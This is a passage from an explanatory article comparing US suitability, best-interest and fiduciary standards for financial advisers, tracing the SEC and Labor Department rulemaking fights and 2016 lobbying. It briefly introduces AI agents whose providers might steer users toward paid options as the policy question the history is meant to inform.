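# Lessons from the fight over adviser fiduciary rules for AI agent loyalty standards

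## What do suitability, best interest and fiduciary duty require?

In the United States, many of the people who advise households on their savings are paid by the companies whose products they recommend. Regulators, courts and the financial industry have argued for decades about what these advisers owe savers. Companies now offer software agents that shop, book and invest for users, which again raises the question of what the law should require of someone who acts for you while somebody else pays them.

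American financial law has three main standards for people who give financial advice. *Suitability*, the older standard for brokers, requires a recommendation to fit the customer's circumstances, though it need not be the best or cheapest option. *Best interest*, the standard for brokers since 2020, adds that the firm may not place its own interest ahead of the customer's. The firm must manage its conflicts of interest but can generally keep them. *Fiduciary duty* is the legal duty of loyalty and care owed by someone who is trusted to act on another person's behalf. The part most relevant here, the *duty of loyalty*, forbids serving oneself or a third party at that person's expense.

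### Who gives the advice

A *broker* is a person or firm that recommends and executes trades. Brokers usually earn a *commission*, a payment for each sale that often comes from the product's maker rather than directly from the customer. An *investment adviser* charges for advice, typically a yearly percentage of the savings it manages, and owes a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. An *insurance agent* sells insurers' contracts, including annuities, in which a saver pays a sum now in return for payments later. Agents also work largely on commission and answer mainly to state regulators.

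One person can hold both a broker's and an adviser's licence and serve the same customer in both roles. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, therefore expects such people to disclose when they are acting in each role, as it explained in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019).

Most of the fight has been about the *rollover*, in which a saver moves money from a workplace plan, such as a 401(k), into an individual retirement account (IRA). The workplace retirement, health and other benefit plans that the Labor Department oversees hold about $13.8 trillion (Department of Labor, 2026). A single recommendation can lead a saver to move most of a working life's savings, and a seller on commission earns nothing if the saver leaves the money where it is.

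### The standards side by side

The suitability standard comes from *2111. Suitability*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. A broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is suitable for at least some investors and for this customer, given the customer's age, finances, tax status, goals, experience and risk tolerance. A series of trades must also not be excessive when taken together. Since June 2020, the rule has not applied where the newer best-interest standard does, so it no longer covers most securities advice to households.

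The newer standard is Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI), which the SEC adopted in 2019. It requires a broker who recommends a securities transaction, an investment strategy or a type of account to act in the retail customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made" (eCFR, *Regulation best interest*). Much of the care it requires comes from the older suitability standard, in stricter form. For example, the limit on excessive trading now applies whether or not the broker controls the account, according to a summary by the trade group SIFMA, *Regulation Best Interest*.

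Federal law has two quite different versions of fiduciary duty. Courts read the investment adviser's version into the 1940 Act's ban on fraud, which doesn't list specific obligations. In 2019 the SEC described it as a duty of care plus a duty of loyalty. The other version comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which gives the Labor Department authority over workplace retirement plans. Under the U.S. Code's *Fiduciary duties*, a plan fiduciary must act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries", with the care and skill of a prudent person in the same role.

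| | Suitability | Best interest (Reg BI) | Fiduciary duty, Advisers Act | Fiduciary duty, ERISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Care** | Reasonable basis to believe the recommendation fits the customer | Reasonable basis to believe it is in this customer's best interest, after weighing the firm's other options | Advice in the client's best interest, after inquiry into the client's goals and the investment | Care and skill of a prudent person in the same role |
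| **Cost** | One factor among many | Seller must always consider it | One factor among many | Plan money may go only to benefits and reasonable expenses |
| **Conflicts** | Broker may not put own interest first; commissions allowed | Firm must disclose or eliminate them, curb sellers' incentives and end certain sales contests | Adviser must eliminate them or disclose them fully enough for informed consent | Law bans pay that varies with the advice, unless an exemption applies |
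| **Disclosure** | None in the rule itself | In writing, by the time of the recommendation: fees, conflicts, limits of the menu | All material facts about the relationship | Under the main exemption: written reasons, fees and conflicts |
| **Continuing duty** | Normally none | Duty attaches to each recommendation | Advice and monitoring, as far as the agreed relationship extends | As long as the person remains a fiduciary |

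None of these standards, including the stricter ones, requires a broker or adviser to recommend the cheapest product. FINRA told its members that brokers under suitability had no obligation to recommend the "least expensive" investment, so long as the recommendation was suitable and the broker was not putting himself first. The SEC takes the same view of advisers, and adds that an adviser who picked the lowest-cost product without considering anything else would breach the fiduciary duty. A client with a high tolerance for risk might reasonably end up in an expensive private equity fund if it suited the rest of the portfolio. The standards differ in how much work the seller must do before recommending a more expensive product, and in whether the seller may profit from the choice.

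The suitability rule restrained conflicts of interest more than its reputation suggests. FINRA lists cases in which it and the SEC found violations because brokers had put their own interests first. One broker recommended a product for its larger commission, another urged customers to borrow so that they would buy more and he would earn more, and a third pushed new share issues to keep his job. The ban on brokers putting themselves first is therefore older than Reg BI. But many of these cases depended on the broker's motive, which is hard to prove when the product also fits the customer. Reg BI shifts part of the burden to before the sale by requiring firms to have written policies for finding and restraining bad incentives.

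The best interest standard and the adviser's fiduciary duty are also closer than their names suggest. In its 2018 draft, the SEC wrote that an adviser must "put its client's interest first". The asset management arm of SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, objected that this went further than earlier statements of the duty, and in the final version the SEC wrote instead that an adviser must not place its own interest ahead of its client's. Reg BI imposes almost the same prohibition on brokers. SEC staff also took the view, in their *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations, that both brokers and advisers should consider reasonably available alternatives.

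The largest remaining difference between a broker's duty and an adviser's is how long each lasts. A broker's duty applies to the recommendation, and FINRA has advised that even an explicit recommendation to keep holding a security normally creates no duty to monitor it afterwards. An adviser who collects a yearly fee on a client's assets has to keep monitoring them, including whether the client is still in the right type of account. But the adviser's duty depends on the scope of the job, and the SEC considers someone who writes a single financial plan for a one-time fee unlikely to have any duty to monitor.

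An adviser may keep a conflict if the client understands it and agrees, but the SEC says that disclosure and consent do not by themselves satisfy the duty to act in the client's best interest. A contract can narrow the services the adviser provides, but it cannot waive the duty. A clause stating that the adviser is not a fiduciary, or waiving all conflicts in advance, is inconsistent with the Act, however sophisticated the client is.

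ERISA forbids conflicted payments and then makes exceptions, whereas the Advisers Act permits a conflict that the client knows about. Under ERISA, a fiduciary may not deal with plan assets for his own benefit, or take personal payment from a party doing business with the plan in a transaction involving those assets. That ban covers ordinary commissions. To receive one, the fiduciary needs a *prohibited transaction exemption*, which is Labor Department permission to accept otherwise banned pay on stated conditions. Becoming an ERISA fiduciary therefore changes how a seller can be paid, which is why the industry has fought hardest over who counts as one.

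### Who is a fiduciary under ERISA?

The statute casts a wide net: anyone who gives investment advice "for a fee or other compensation, direct or indirect" on a plan's money is a fiduciary. In 1975 the Labor Department narrowed this with a regulation that lawyers call the *five-part test*. The department formally restored it to the rulebook in March 2026, after courts struck down a 2024 replacement that had never taken effect. The law firm Proskauer numbers the parts in Proskauer's *What's Old Is New Again* (2026). In plain words, a person gives investment advice only if:

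1. the person advises on the value of securities or other property, or recommends buying or selling them;
2. the person does so on a regular basis;
3. the two sides have a mutual agreement, arrangement or understanding about the advice;
4. they understand that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions;
5. they understand that the person will tailor the advice to the particular needs of the plan or account.

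Someone who fails any one part of the test is not a fiduciary on the basis of their advice. The regulation, the eCFR's *Definition of "Fiduciary"*, has a separate route for someone with discretionary power to buy and sell for the plan, who need not advise regularly. Some parts of the advice test are less strict than their wording suggests. The understanding need not be in writing, and the advice need not be the only thing the saver relies on. The Department of Labor's *1975 Fiduciary Rule* (1975), which explains the test, refers to "one of the primary bases" for investing.

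The statute itself adds a requirement to the five parts, which is that the adviser be paid for the advice. The phrase "direct or indirect" compensation seems broad enough to include a commission from a product's maker, although the commission might pay for the sale rather than the advice that came with it. When a federal court in Texas vacated the department's 2024 rule, it accepted that one of the rule's flaws was treating any compensation from the sale of a recommended product as a fee for advice, according to *Texas District Court Vacates DOL Fiduciary Rule* (2026), a note by the retirement consultancy October Three.

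For rollovers, the second part usually decides the matter. A seller might meet a worker at retirement, recommend moving her 401(k) into an IRA, collect a commission and never advise her again. Because he advised her only once, he did not give advice on a regular basis, no matter how much money she moved or how heavily she relied on him.

The Department of Labor added another obstacle in *Advisory Opinion 2005-23A* (2005), known as the Deseret letter because it was addressed to Deseret Mutual, a Utah benefits administrator. The department reasoned that a recommendation to take money out of a plan is not a recommendation about any particular investment, and that advice on where to put the money afterward concerns funds that no longer belong to the plan. Under this reasoning, ERISA governs almost no part of a rollover recommendation. The department openly accepted that an outsider could recommend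 a rollover into an IRA that would pay him fees, and that this would not be self-dealing.

In 2020 the department reversed its own reading. It withdrew the Deseret letter and argued that a first rollover recommendation could meet the regular-basis part of the five-part test if it opened an advisory relationship that both sides expected to continue. Two courts found this inconsistent with the test, according to the benefits law firm Groom Law Group (2026). The department has since revived the letter. Firms that had accepted fiduciary status for rollover advice may now decline it, according to *DOL revives narrower definition of fiduciary investment advice* (2026), a note by the benefits consultancy Mercer.

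Someone who is already a fiduciary of the plan, however, remains one when a participant asks about leaving the plan. RIA Compliance Consultants warns in *Rollover Compliance After the Vacatur of the DOL's 2024 Fiduciary Rule* (2026) that advisers with an existing advisory relationship may also meet the fiduciary test, depending on the facts.

Whether regularity is a sensible test depends on what one thinks makes a relationship fiduciary. Daniel Aronowitz, who oversees ERISA at the Department of Labor, defended the return of the 1975 test, arguing that brokers and insurance agents should not carry ERISA's duties where there is no "relationship of trust and confidence". Tim Hauser, who retired in December 2025 after nearly 35 years at the department, disagreed. He argued in Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026) that insurance agents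 should not be able to present themselves as investment professionals and escape those duties. The number of meetings seems a poor measure of trust, since a client may decide to move their savings at the first one. But counting meetings does let sellers know in advance which law applies.

Other duties still apply to a rollover recommendation that ERISA does not cover. Brokers must meet the best-interest standard, which covers rollovers into IRAs, and investment advisers' fiduciary duty extends to rollover advice. State law governs insurance agents who hold neither a broker's nor an adviser's licence.

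### Illustration: a $200,000 rollover

In a hypothetical example, a saver retires with $200,000 in a workplace plan, and a seller can recommend either of two products for the new IRA. Product A costs the saver 2.5% a year, and its maker pays the seller a 6% commission, or $12,000. Product B costs 0.5% a year and pays no commission. The full $200,000 goes into the account either way, and the underlying investments grow by 6% a year before costs. The example leaves out taxes and withdrawals.

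| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Commission to the seller | $12,000 | $0 |
| Yearly cost to the saver | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Yearly growth after costs | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Value after ten years | $200,000 × 1.035¹⁰ ≈ $282,100 | $200,000 × 1.055¹⁰ ≈ $341,600 |

The saver in A ends up about $59,500 behind, nearly five times what the seller earned. A could still be the right choice, because it may carry guarantees that B lacks, such as a minimum yearly withdrawal that continues even if markets fall. A saver who fears outliving her money may think that worth two percentage points a year. If she would not pay that much for it, A is as good a choice as B only if A's investments grow by 8% a year while B's grow by 6%.

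Under suitability, the seller could recommend A if he understood it and had reasonable grounds to think it fitted her age, finances and need for ready cash. He would not have to show that A was better than B, and the rule itself would not make him disclose the $12,000. He would break the rule if he chose A for the commission, but a regulator would have to find evidence of that motive in a sale that looked suitable on paper.

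The best interest standard requires more before the sale. The seller must weigh A's cost and have a reasonable basis to believe that A is in this saver's best interest, which in practice means a reason, such as the guarantee, that justifies the extra 2% for her. The seller must also disclose the fees and the conflict to her in writing, but the commission remains lawful. If the firm does not sell B, though, the seller may never compare A with B. A summary by the law firm Willkie, *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest* (2019), describes the alternatives a broker must consider as those "offered by the broker-dealer". The firm must then disclose that its product range is limited and prevent the limits from leading to recommendations that put the firm first.

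An investment adviser would have to reasonably conclude that the guarantee outweighs the cost given her goals, and explain the $12,000 well enough for her to give informed consent, though her signature would not excuse bad advice. If the relationship continued, the adviser would also have to check in later years whether A still served her. Those checks could help her a good deal, since she would pay for A every year and might stop needing the guarantee.

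An ERISA fiduciary could not take the $12,000 without an exemption. The main one, PTE 2020-02, requires the firm to analyse beforehand whether the rollover is in her best interest and to give her the specific reasons in writing, along with the services, fees and material conflicts (Antonakakis, 2026, *DOL Rollover Requirements Under PTE 2020-02 Remain in Effect*, written for his law firm's clients). The firm must also acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary, and review its compliance every year in a report that a senior executive certifies. But a seller who advises her only this once will usually fail the five-part test and have none of these duties. If he is a broker, the best interest standard governs the sale. If he is only an insurance agent and A is an annuity that is not a security, state insurance rules apply.

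### AI agents and their providers

An *AI agent* is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as comparing insurance policies, booking a flight or buying a washing machine. Its *provider* is the company that develops or operates it, and any legal duty would fall on that company. A provider can be in the same position as a broker when the user asks for the best option and a merchant is willing to pay for the sale. *Steering* is moving the user toward an option because the provider gets paid for it. The SEC confirmed in 2019 that "robo-advisers", registered investment advisers that deliver their advice through software, owe clients the same fiduciary duty as any other adviser. But Reg BI, the Advisers Act and ERISA's rules on advice all concern investments, so none covers an agent that books a flight or chooses a phone plan.

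## Why did two federal agencies write rules for the same advice?

Congress and the states divided authority over financial advice by type of account and product long before rollovers were common. A rollover moves money out of the Labor Department's jurisdiction and into that of the SEC, state insurance regulators or both, so one conversation about a rollover can fall under several regulators.

### Who regulates each part of a rollover

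The SEC and FINRA both supervise brokers. FINRA works under the SEC's oversight, adds its own rules and disciplines brokers who break them. State regulators license insurance agents and supervise annuity sales, mostly by adopting model rules from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC issued a suitability rule for annuities in 2010 and added a best interest standard in 2020 to align it with Reg BI, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suitability standards for life and annuities* reports that every state had adopted a best interest standard for annuity sales by April 2025.

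| Part of the rollover | Who regulates it | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| Savings still in the 401(k) | Labor Department | ERISA fiduciary duty |
| Recommendation to move them to an IRA | SEC and FINRA for a broker; SEC or a state for an investment adviser; Labor Department only if the seller meets the five-part test | Best interest for a broker; fiduciary duty for an adviser |
| Mutual funds, stocks and bonds in the IRA | SEC, plus FINRA for brokers | As above |
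| Variable annuity, whose value follows the markets | SEC, FINRA and state insurance regulators | Best interest |
| Fixed annuity, on which the insurer guarantees a return | State insurance regulators | State best interest rule |
| Conflicted pay for fiduciary advice on an IRA | Labor Department writes the exemptions; Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces the ban | Prohibited transaction rules |

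Which rule applies can depend as much on the account as on the product. The states' model rule covers recommendations of annuities but excludes contracts that fund an employer's plan, according to IRI's *State Standards of Conduct Tracker* (2022), compiled by an insurance trade group. An annuity inside a 401(k) therefore falls to the Labor Department, while a similar annuity in an IRA falls to the state. The rule can also depend on the employer, since the Labor Department's main exemption covers private-sector plans and IRAs, whereas Reg BI also reaches savers in church and government plans, according to JD Supra's *FINRA's Focus on Account Recommendations and Rollovers*.

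### The broker exclusion in the Advisers Act

The SEC also has separate rules for brokers and investment advisers. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defined an adviser as anyone in the business of giving advice on securities for pay, but it excluded brokers whose advice was "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and who received "no special compensation" for it. Some brokers at the time charged only commissions, while others charged separately for advice, and Congress meant to exclude the commission-only group. In October 1940, the SEC's general counsel confirmed that a broker who charged specifically for advice should count as an adviser.

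In the 1990s brokers increasingly offered *fee-based accounts*, in which the customer paid a flat fee or a percentage of the account's value for a package of trading, advice and record-keeping. The fee was not a commission, so it counted as special compensation and would have made the brokers investment advisers. The SEC thought these accounts were ordinary brokerage priced differently. In 1999 it proposed to exempt them and said it would act as if the exemption were already in force. The final rule, issued in April 2005, required brokers to warn customers that "Our interests may not always be the same as yours."

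The Financial Planning Association, a professional body with more than 27,000 members, sued the SEC. Many of its members were investment advisers who competed with these brokers for customers, and the SEC had exempted the brokers from duties that the planners still had. In March 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., vacated the rule by two votes to one. Judge Rogers (2007), in *Financial Planning Association v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, reasoned for the majority that Congress had already decided which brokers to exclude from the Act. The SEC had relied on its power to exempt "other persons", which did not cover brokers because the Act already dealt with them. The agency had also not used this power in six decades to widen an exclusion that Congress had written.

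The court saw no convincing evidence for the SEC's argument that Congress wanted to spare brokers from regulation under two laws at once. Brokers were already subject to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 when Congress passed the Advisers Act, which expressly allowed for overlap. Judge Merrick Garland, dissenting, found the words "other persons" and "within the intent of this paragraph" unclear. Courts at the time generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so he would have upheld the exemption.

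ThinkAdvisor's *FPA Wins Appeal on Merrill/BD Rule; SEC Concedes* (2007) reported that SIFMA urged the SEC to seek a rehearing, but the agency declined. Firms then had to convert their fee-based accounts into either advisory accounts, which carried a fiduciary duty, or commission accounts, which did not.

The ruling enforced the 1940 Act as written, but the result was awkward. Brokers who charged a yearly fee now had to become fiduciaries, even though the fee gave them less reason to favour one product over another. The Act still excluded brokers who earned more from some products than from others, as long as their advice remained incidental to sales, so the fiduciary duty did not cover the conflict that most worried reformers. Yearly fees create conflicts too, and several small brokers told researchers that it seemed wrong to collect one for doing nothing with an account.

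### Did investors know who owed them what?

The SEC had meanwhile commissioned the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, to find out how the industry worked and what investors understood about it. Hung, Clancy and colleagues (2008), in *Investor and Industry Perspectives on Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers*, surveyed 654 households in the autumn of 2007 and held six focus groups. One question asked which professionals the law required to act in the client's best interest. Respondents could tick as many as they liked:

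| Type of professional | Share who thought the law required it |
|---|---|
| Investment advisers | 49% |
| Brokers | 42% |
| Financial advisors or consultants | 59% |
| Financial planners | 55% |

About half of respondents did not know that investment advisers had this duty, and more than two in five believed that brokers, who were then under the suitability standard, did too. Respondents most often attributed the duty to "financial advisors or consultants", which are job titles rather than legal categories. Employees of both kinds of firm used these titles, so a saver could not tell from them which duty applied. "Financial advisor" was also the title that respondents most often gave for their own professional.

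Many were also unsure what they paid. Among respondents who got advice from an individual professional, 41 said they paid nothing for it, perhaps because customers are never billed for the commissions a product's maker pays. The sample was richer and better educated than the country as a whole, so the survey probably understated the confusion. The researchers acknowledged in their summary, *Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers* (2008), that even with regulatory filings, websites and interviews, they could not always tell whether a firm was a broker, an adviser or both.

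Most participants were still satisfied with the professionals they used. The confusion may have done little harm, or clients may have been unable to see the harm. The study was not designed to determine which explanation is right, because it measured beliefs and did not compare the quality of the advice.

### Section 913 and the SEC's inaction

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered ending the division. In 2009 the House of Representatives proposed treating everyone who advised investors as a fiduciary, according to ThinkAdvisor (2011). Section 913 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, instead required the SEC to study the standards for brokers and advisers, including any gaps and overlaps between them. It then allowed the SEC to write a common standard, but did not require it to.

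The SEC could choose to require both professions to serve the retail customer's best interest "without regard to the financial or other interest" of the person giving the advice. Those words suggest a strict duty of loyalty. But under section 913, earning a commission would not by itself violate the new standard, so brokers could have become fiduciaries and still earned commissions.

The SEC staff's study, delivered in January 2011, recommended a uniform fiduciary standard for personalised advice to retail customers, "no less stringent" than the one for investment advisers (SEC, 2011). The staff's main reason was the confusion that RAND had documented: "retail investors should not have to parse through legal distinctions" to learn what kind of advice they were entitled to. The staff also wanted investors to keep their choice of fee arrangements. SIFMA applauded the recommendation, according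 to Financial Planning's *SEC Recommends Uniform Fiduciary Standard*.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, both Republicans, opposed releasing the study as drafted. Casey and Paredes (2011), in *Statement Regarding Study On Investment Advisers And Broker-Dealers*, accepted that investor confusion was serious but objected that the staff had not shown that either regime systematically harmed investors. They also feared that a new standard would leave savers with fewer advisers to choose from and higher prices. Before the SEC wrote any rule, they wanted it to compare the products each profession recommended and investors' returns under the two regimes, adjusted for risk and the kind of investor. They did not rule out supporting a uniform standard later.

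Their criticism of the evidence was fair, since researchers cannot measure people's losses by surveying their beliefs. But the research they wanted would take years, and as they pointed out, section 913 set no deadline for a rule. Later that year, an SEC official confirmed that the timetable had slipped because members of Congress wanted a fuller cost-benefit analysis (InvestmentNews, *DOL*, 2011). In March 2013, more than two years after the study, the SEC asked the public for data to help it in "considering whether to make new rules" (SEC, 2013). It did not adopt a new standard for brokers until Reg BI in 2019.

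### Why the Labor Department acted instead

The Labor Department had its own reason to act because retirement saving had changed since it wrote the five-part test in 1975. At that time, IRAs were a year old and the 401(k) did not exist. Professionals invested for most workers who had a workplace pension, and the test suited advisers who served those professionals over many years. By 2010, millions of workers had to choose their own investments and decide what to do with the money when they left a job. Americans now hold more than $18 trillion in 401(k) plans and IRAs, according to InvestmentNews' *Government 'mystery shopper' finds IRA fiduciary oversight is lacking*. The department could also act without an SEC vote because its authority came from ERISA.

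The Labor Department's authority was much weaker over IRAs than over workplace plans. ERISA's duties of loyalty and care apply to workplace plans, and the department and plan members can sue to enforce them. For IRAs, the tax code bans fiduciaries from taking conflicted pay and imposes a tax on those who do. The department can define who counts as a fiduciary under that ban and grant exemptions from it, but the IRS collects the tax.

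This split has weakened enforcement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined it in *Retirement Investments* (2024). *Watchdog casts doubt on federal oversight of conflicts of interest*, an account of the audit, says the Labor Department has no authority to audit IRAs for banned transactions, so it can rarely refer a case to the IRS. PLANADVISER's *Government Watchdog Finds IRA Fiduciary Oversight 'Lacking'* reported that the GAO recommended that the IRS find violations without waiting for referrals and that the two agencies formalize their cooperation. For IRAs, then, the department's most effective tool was the power to attach conditions to its exemptions.

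In October 2010 the department proposed to remove parts of the five-part test, which would have made many more people fiduciaries. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2011) noted that lawyers expected these to include advisers to IRAs. The financial industry objected that the rule would limit commissions and raise costs. According to the employers' group HR Policy Association, the proposal could also have reached well beyond household advice, covering routine property appraisals and the swap contracts that pension funds use to hedge risk.

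Some of the opposition came from Democrats. Representative Barney Frank, co-namesake of the Dodd-Frank Act, asked the Labor secretary to propose the rule again. The department had by then received more than 260 written comments, held two days of hearings and met interested parties more than three dozen times. In September 2011 it withdrew the draft and promised a narrower definition, more economic analysis and exemptions that would let brokers keep receiving commissions (*US Labor Department's EBSA to re-propose rule on definition of a fiduciary*). The New Democrat Coalition (2011), a group of centrist House Democrats, welcomed the withdrawal and warned that the original version would have created uncertainty for millions of savers.

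The department expected to publish a new draft in early 2012. It took until 2015, and the final rule came in 2016.

### How divided authority shaped the outcome

Because two agencies were writing rules for the same advice, firms could support the one whose rule they found more acceptable. In January 2011 SIFMA praised the SEC staff's uniform fiduciary standard, and that September it welcomed the withdrawal of the Labor Department's rule, which it had criticised for lacking a cost-benefit analysis. Both proposals would have made brokers fiduciaries, but Section 913 protected commissions, while the Labor Department's approach made them illegal unless an exemption allowed them. SIFMA's positions are consistent with a wish to protect commissions, although a firm could also sincerely prefer one national standard to two.

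Divided authority also made delay easier. In 2011 the Labor Department promised to coordinate with the SEC so that their rules would be compatible, just as the SEC's timetable was slipping. Each agency could cite the other's unfinished work as a reason for caution, though there is less evidence that either deliberately waited. The SEC official blamed demands from Congress for more analysis, and the Labor Department faced similar demands, so political pressure might have slowed a single regulator as well. But a single regulator would have had more trouble avoiding responsibility for leaving the older standards in force.

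State regulators have been more receptive to the complaint about double regulation that failed in court in 2007. The NAIC's annuity rule has a safe harbour for sellers who already comply with Reg BI or a comparable standard. ThinkAdvisor's *Draft Guidelines Could Shape States' Efforts to Regulate Annuity Sellers* (2025) reports that in late 2025 some regulators wanted new guidance to protect annuity sellers from simultaneous federal and state oversight, while others wanted it to help states enforce their sales standards. Such an exemption avoids duplicated work if the other regulator checks that sellers comply, but it removes a layer of protection for savers if that regulator doesn't.

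There is a reasonable case for keeping specialised regulators. An annuity's value depends on whether the insurer can pay decades later, which state insurance regulators are equipped to judge. In a workplace plan, unlike an ordinary brokerage account, an employer picks the menu of investments. Most of the advisory firms that RAND interviewed wanted brokers and advisers to remain under different rules, because brokers sell the products they give advice about. But firms registered as both brokers and advisers complained about the cost of following two sets of rules that sometimes contradicted each other.

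Specialisation makes more sense for supervising products than for supervising a conversation that takes place before anyone has chosen one. A worker who asks whether to leave her 401(k) doesn't yet know whether she will end up with a mutual fund or an annuity, and an AI agent she asked to compare them wouldn't know either. But the seller's duty to her may depend on which one she buys.

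## How did industry lobbying shape the 2016 fiduciary rule?

Lobbying delayed the Labor Department's fiduciary rule and softened its terms, but the department still issued it. President Obama revived the stalled project on February 23, 2015, in a speech at AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans. The Department of Labor (2015) included a line from that day in its fact sheet: "You want to give financial advice, you've got to put your client's interests first." The department published a new proposal that April and the final rule in April 2016.

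### Who became a fiduciary

Under the 2016 rule, almost anyone who recommended an investment to a retirement saver for pay became a fiduciary. According to the Department of Labor's *DOL Finalizes Rule to Address Conflicts of Interest in Retirement Advice*, a recommendation was any communication that a person would reasonably view as a suggestion to do something or not do it, a definition modelled on FINRA's. Pay included commissions and any other money the seller would not have received without the sale. The rule applied only if the seller had also acknowledged being a fiduciary, agreed to base the advice on the saver's needs, or directed the advice at a particular saver about a particular decision. Most sales conversations would meet the last condition.

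The department dropped the five-part test's requirements that advice be given on a regular basis, under a mutual agreement, and as a primary basis for decisions. It also expressly covered rollovers and overrode the Deseret letter, as opponents of the rule noted in the House Committee on Education and the Workforce's *Disapproving the Rule Submitted by the Department of Labor* (2016). A seller who met a retiring worker once and recommended moving her 401(k) into an IRA would now be her fiduciary.

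The definition of advice excluded newsletters, talk shows and general education about saving. A seller could urge a customer to hire him, as long as he did not also recommend a rollover or a product. Sellers could also deal at arm's length with professional money managers, or with anyone responsible for at least $50 million, on the theory that such customers could look after themselves.

### What the Best Interest Contract required

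By itself, the wider definition would have outlawed much of the industry's pay, including commissions. The department therefore issued a new prohibited transaction exemption alongside the rule. Under the Department of Labor's *Best Interest Contract Exemption* (2016), firms could keep collecting commissions and payments from fund companies on certain conditions. For advice on an IRA, a firm had to sign up to those conditions in a written contract with the saver:

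- The firm acknowledged that it and its advisers were fiduciaries.
- It accepted the "impartial conduct standards", which required prudent advice in the saver's best interest, no more than reasonable pay and no misleading statements.
- It gave a warranty that it had policies to hold its advisers to those standards. It could not use bonuses or other incentives that encouraged advisers to break them.
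- It disclosed its fees, its conflicts of interest and the payments it expected from third parties.

The adviser had to act without regard to his own or the firm's financial interests, wording close to what Congress had offered the SEC in section 913. The exemption set no cap on pay. Whether a commission was reasonable depended on the services the saver received.

The department insisted on a contract because IRA owners, unlike members of workplace plans, could not sue a disloyal fiduciary. The only sanction was a tax on conflicted pay, generally 15% of the amount involved, which the fiduciary had to self-report. The contract let IRA owners sue for breach of contract if a firm broke its promises.

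Firms could not use the contract's other terms to take that right away by disclaiming liability, requiring arbitration in a distant city or making savers give up the right to join a class action in court. They could, however, send individual disputes to arbitration and have savers waive punitive damages. The department thought class actions mattered because one saver's loss is often too small to justify a claim, even when a firm's pay practices have cost thousands of savers money.

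In the $200,000 rollover example, the seller could still have taken his $12,000 commission on the expensive Product A. But if he had no good reason to think its guarantee was worth the extra cost to the saver, she could have claimed her losses from his firm. She could not have won merely because A later performed badly, since the standards applied to what he knew when he made the recommendation.

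Firms advising workplace plans had to meet the same standards but did not need a contract. Advisers who earned a level fee, such as a fixed percentage of the account, did not need one either, but they had to acknowledge their fiduciary status and record why a rollover was in the saver's best interest. The department excluded robo-advice from the exemption unless the provider charged a level fee, so firms could not use the exemption to collect commissions on recommendations made by software.

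### Who fought over the rule?

Trade groups for brokers, insurers and mutual funds opposed the rule, as did the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Brokers and insurance agents stood to lose commissions unless they accepted new liability. Fund companies relied on those brokers to sell their products. The Chamber argued that the rule would make it harder for small businesses to offer retirement plans.

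AARP, the Consumer Federation of America and the Financial Planning Coalition supported the rule. The coalition's members included the National Association of Personal Financial Advisors, whose planners charge fees and take no commissions. Planners who already served as fiduciaries also had a commercial reason to want their competitors held to the same duty.

The groups' disclosures to Congress give some idea of their resources. The figures below cover each group's lobbying on all issues and come from two 2016 InvestmentNews articles, *Adviser groups step up lobbying as DOL rule nears completion* and *Brokerage groups' higher spending on lobbying doesn't kill DOL fiduciary rule*.

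| Group | Position | 2014 | 2015 | First half of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFMA (securities firms) | Against | $7.5 million | $7.7 million | $3.2 million |
| Investment Company Institute (mutual funds) | Against | $5.2 million | $5.5 million | $2.5 million |
| National Association of Insurance and Financial Advisors | Against | $2.8 million | $2.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Financial Services Institute (independent brokers) | Against | $685,000 | $829,000 | $360,000 |
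| Insured Retirement Institute (annuities) | Against | $230,000 | $360,000 | $160,000 |
| AARP | For | $9.0 million | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| Consumer Federation of America | For | $90,000 | $70,000 | n/a |
| Financial Planning Coalition | For | $50,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

The five opposing groups' combined spending rose only about 2%, from about $16.4 million in 2014 to $16.8 million in 2015. The clearest increases came from two smaller groups that attributed them to the rule. A Financial Services Institute executive explained his group's extra spending in "three letters: D-O-L". The larger groups already had permanent lobbying operations and could redirect them without spending much more.

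The gap between the two sides was still large. Apart from AARP, which lobbies on many matters besides investment advice, the supporters in the table spent a total of $110,000 in 2015. They relied more on grass-roots campaigning, according to InvestmentNews' *Groups opposing DOL fiduciary rule step up lobbying spending* (2015). Jeff Yamada, an adviser who favoured the rule, made the only count that includes individual firms. He concluded that opponents had outspent supporters by $50 million to $5 million, but it is hard to know how much of either sum went toward lobbying on this rule.

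Some groups also gave more to campaigns. By the end of March 2016, the American Council of Life Insurers had donated $734,000 to members of Congress, more than in the entire previous two-year cycle, according to InvestmentNews' *Insurance groups opposed to DOL fiduciary rule step up campaign spending* (2016).

Both sides also made their case directly to the department. It received more than 3,000 comment letters on the 2015 proposal and over 300,000 petition submissions, heard more than 75 speakers over four days in August 2015, and held more than 100 meetings.

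### The industry's case

Opponents in the industry and Congress objected to making brokers fiduciaries under ERISA because they thought the exemption's conditions were too costly to meet. They generally did not dispute that advisers should act in their customers' best interest.

They mainly argued that savers with small accounts would lose access to advice. The department itself accepted that someone who trades once every few years may pay less in commissions than in yearly fees. If the contract made commissions too risky, firms might move customers to fee accounts or drop those with little money. Brian Reid, chief economist of the Investment Company Institute, told a House subcommittee in June 2015 that the proposal would "significantly harm the prospects of millions of workers". The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, a federal office with no commercial interest in the rule,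 warned that advisers might stop serving small businesses' retirement plans.

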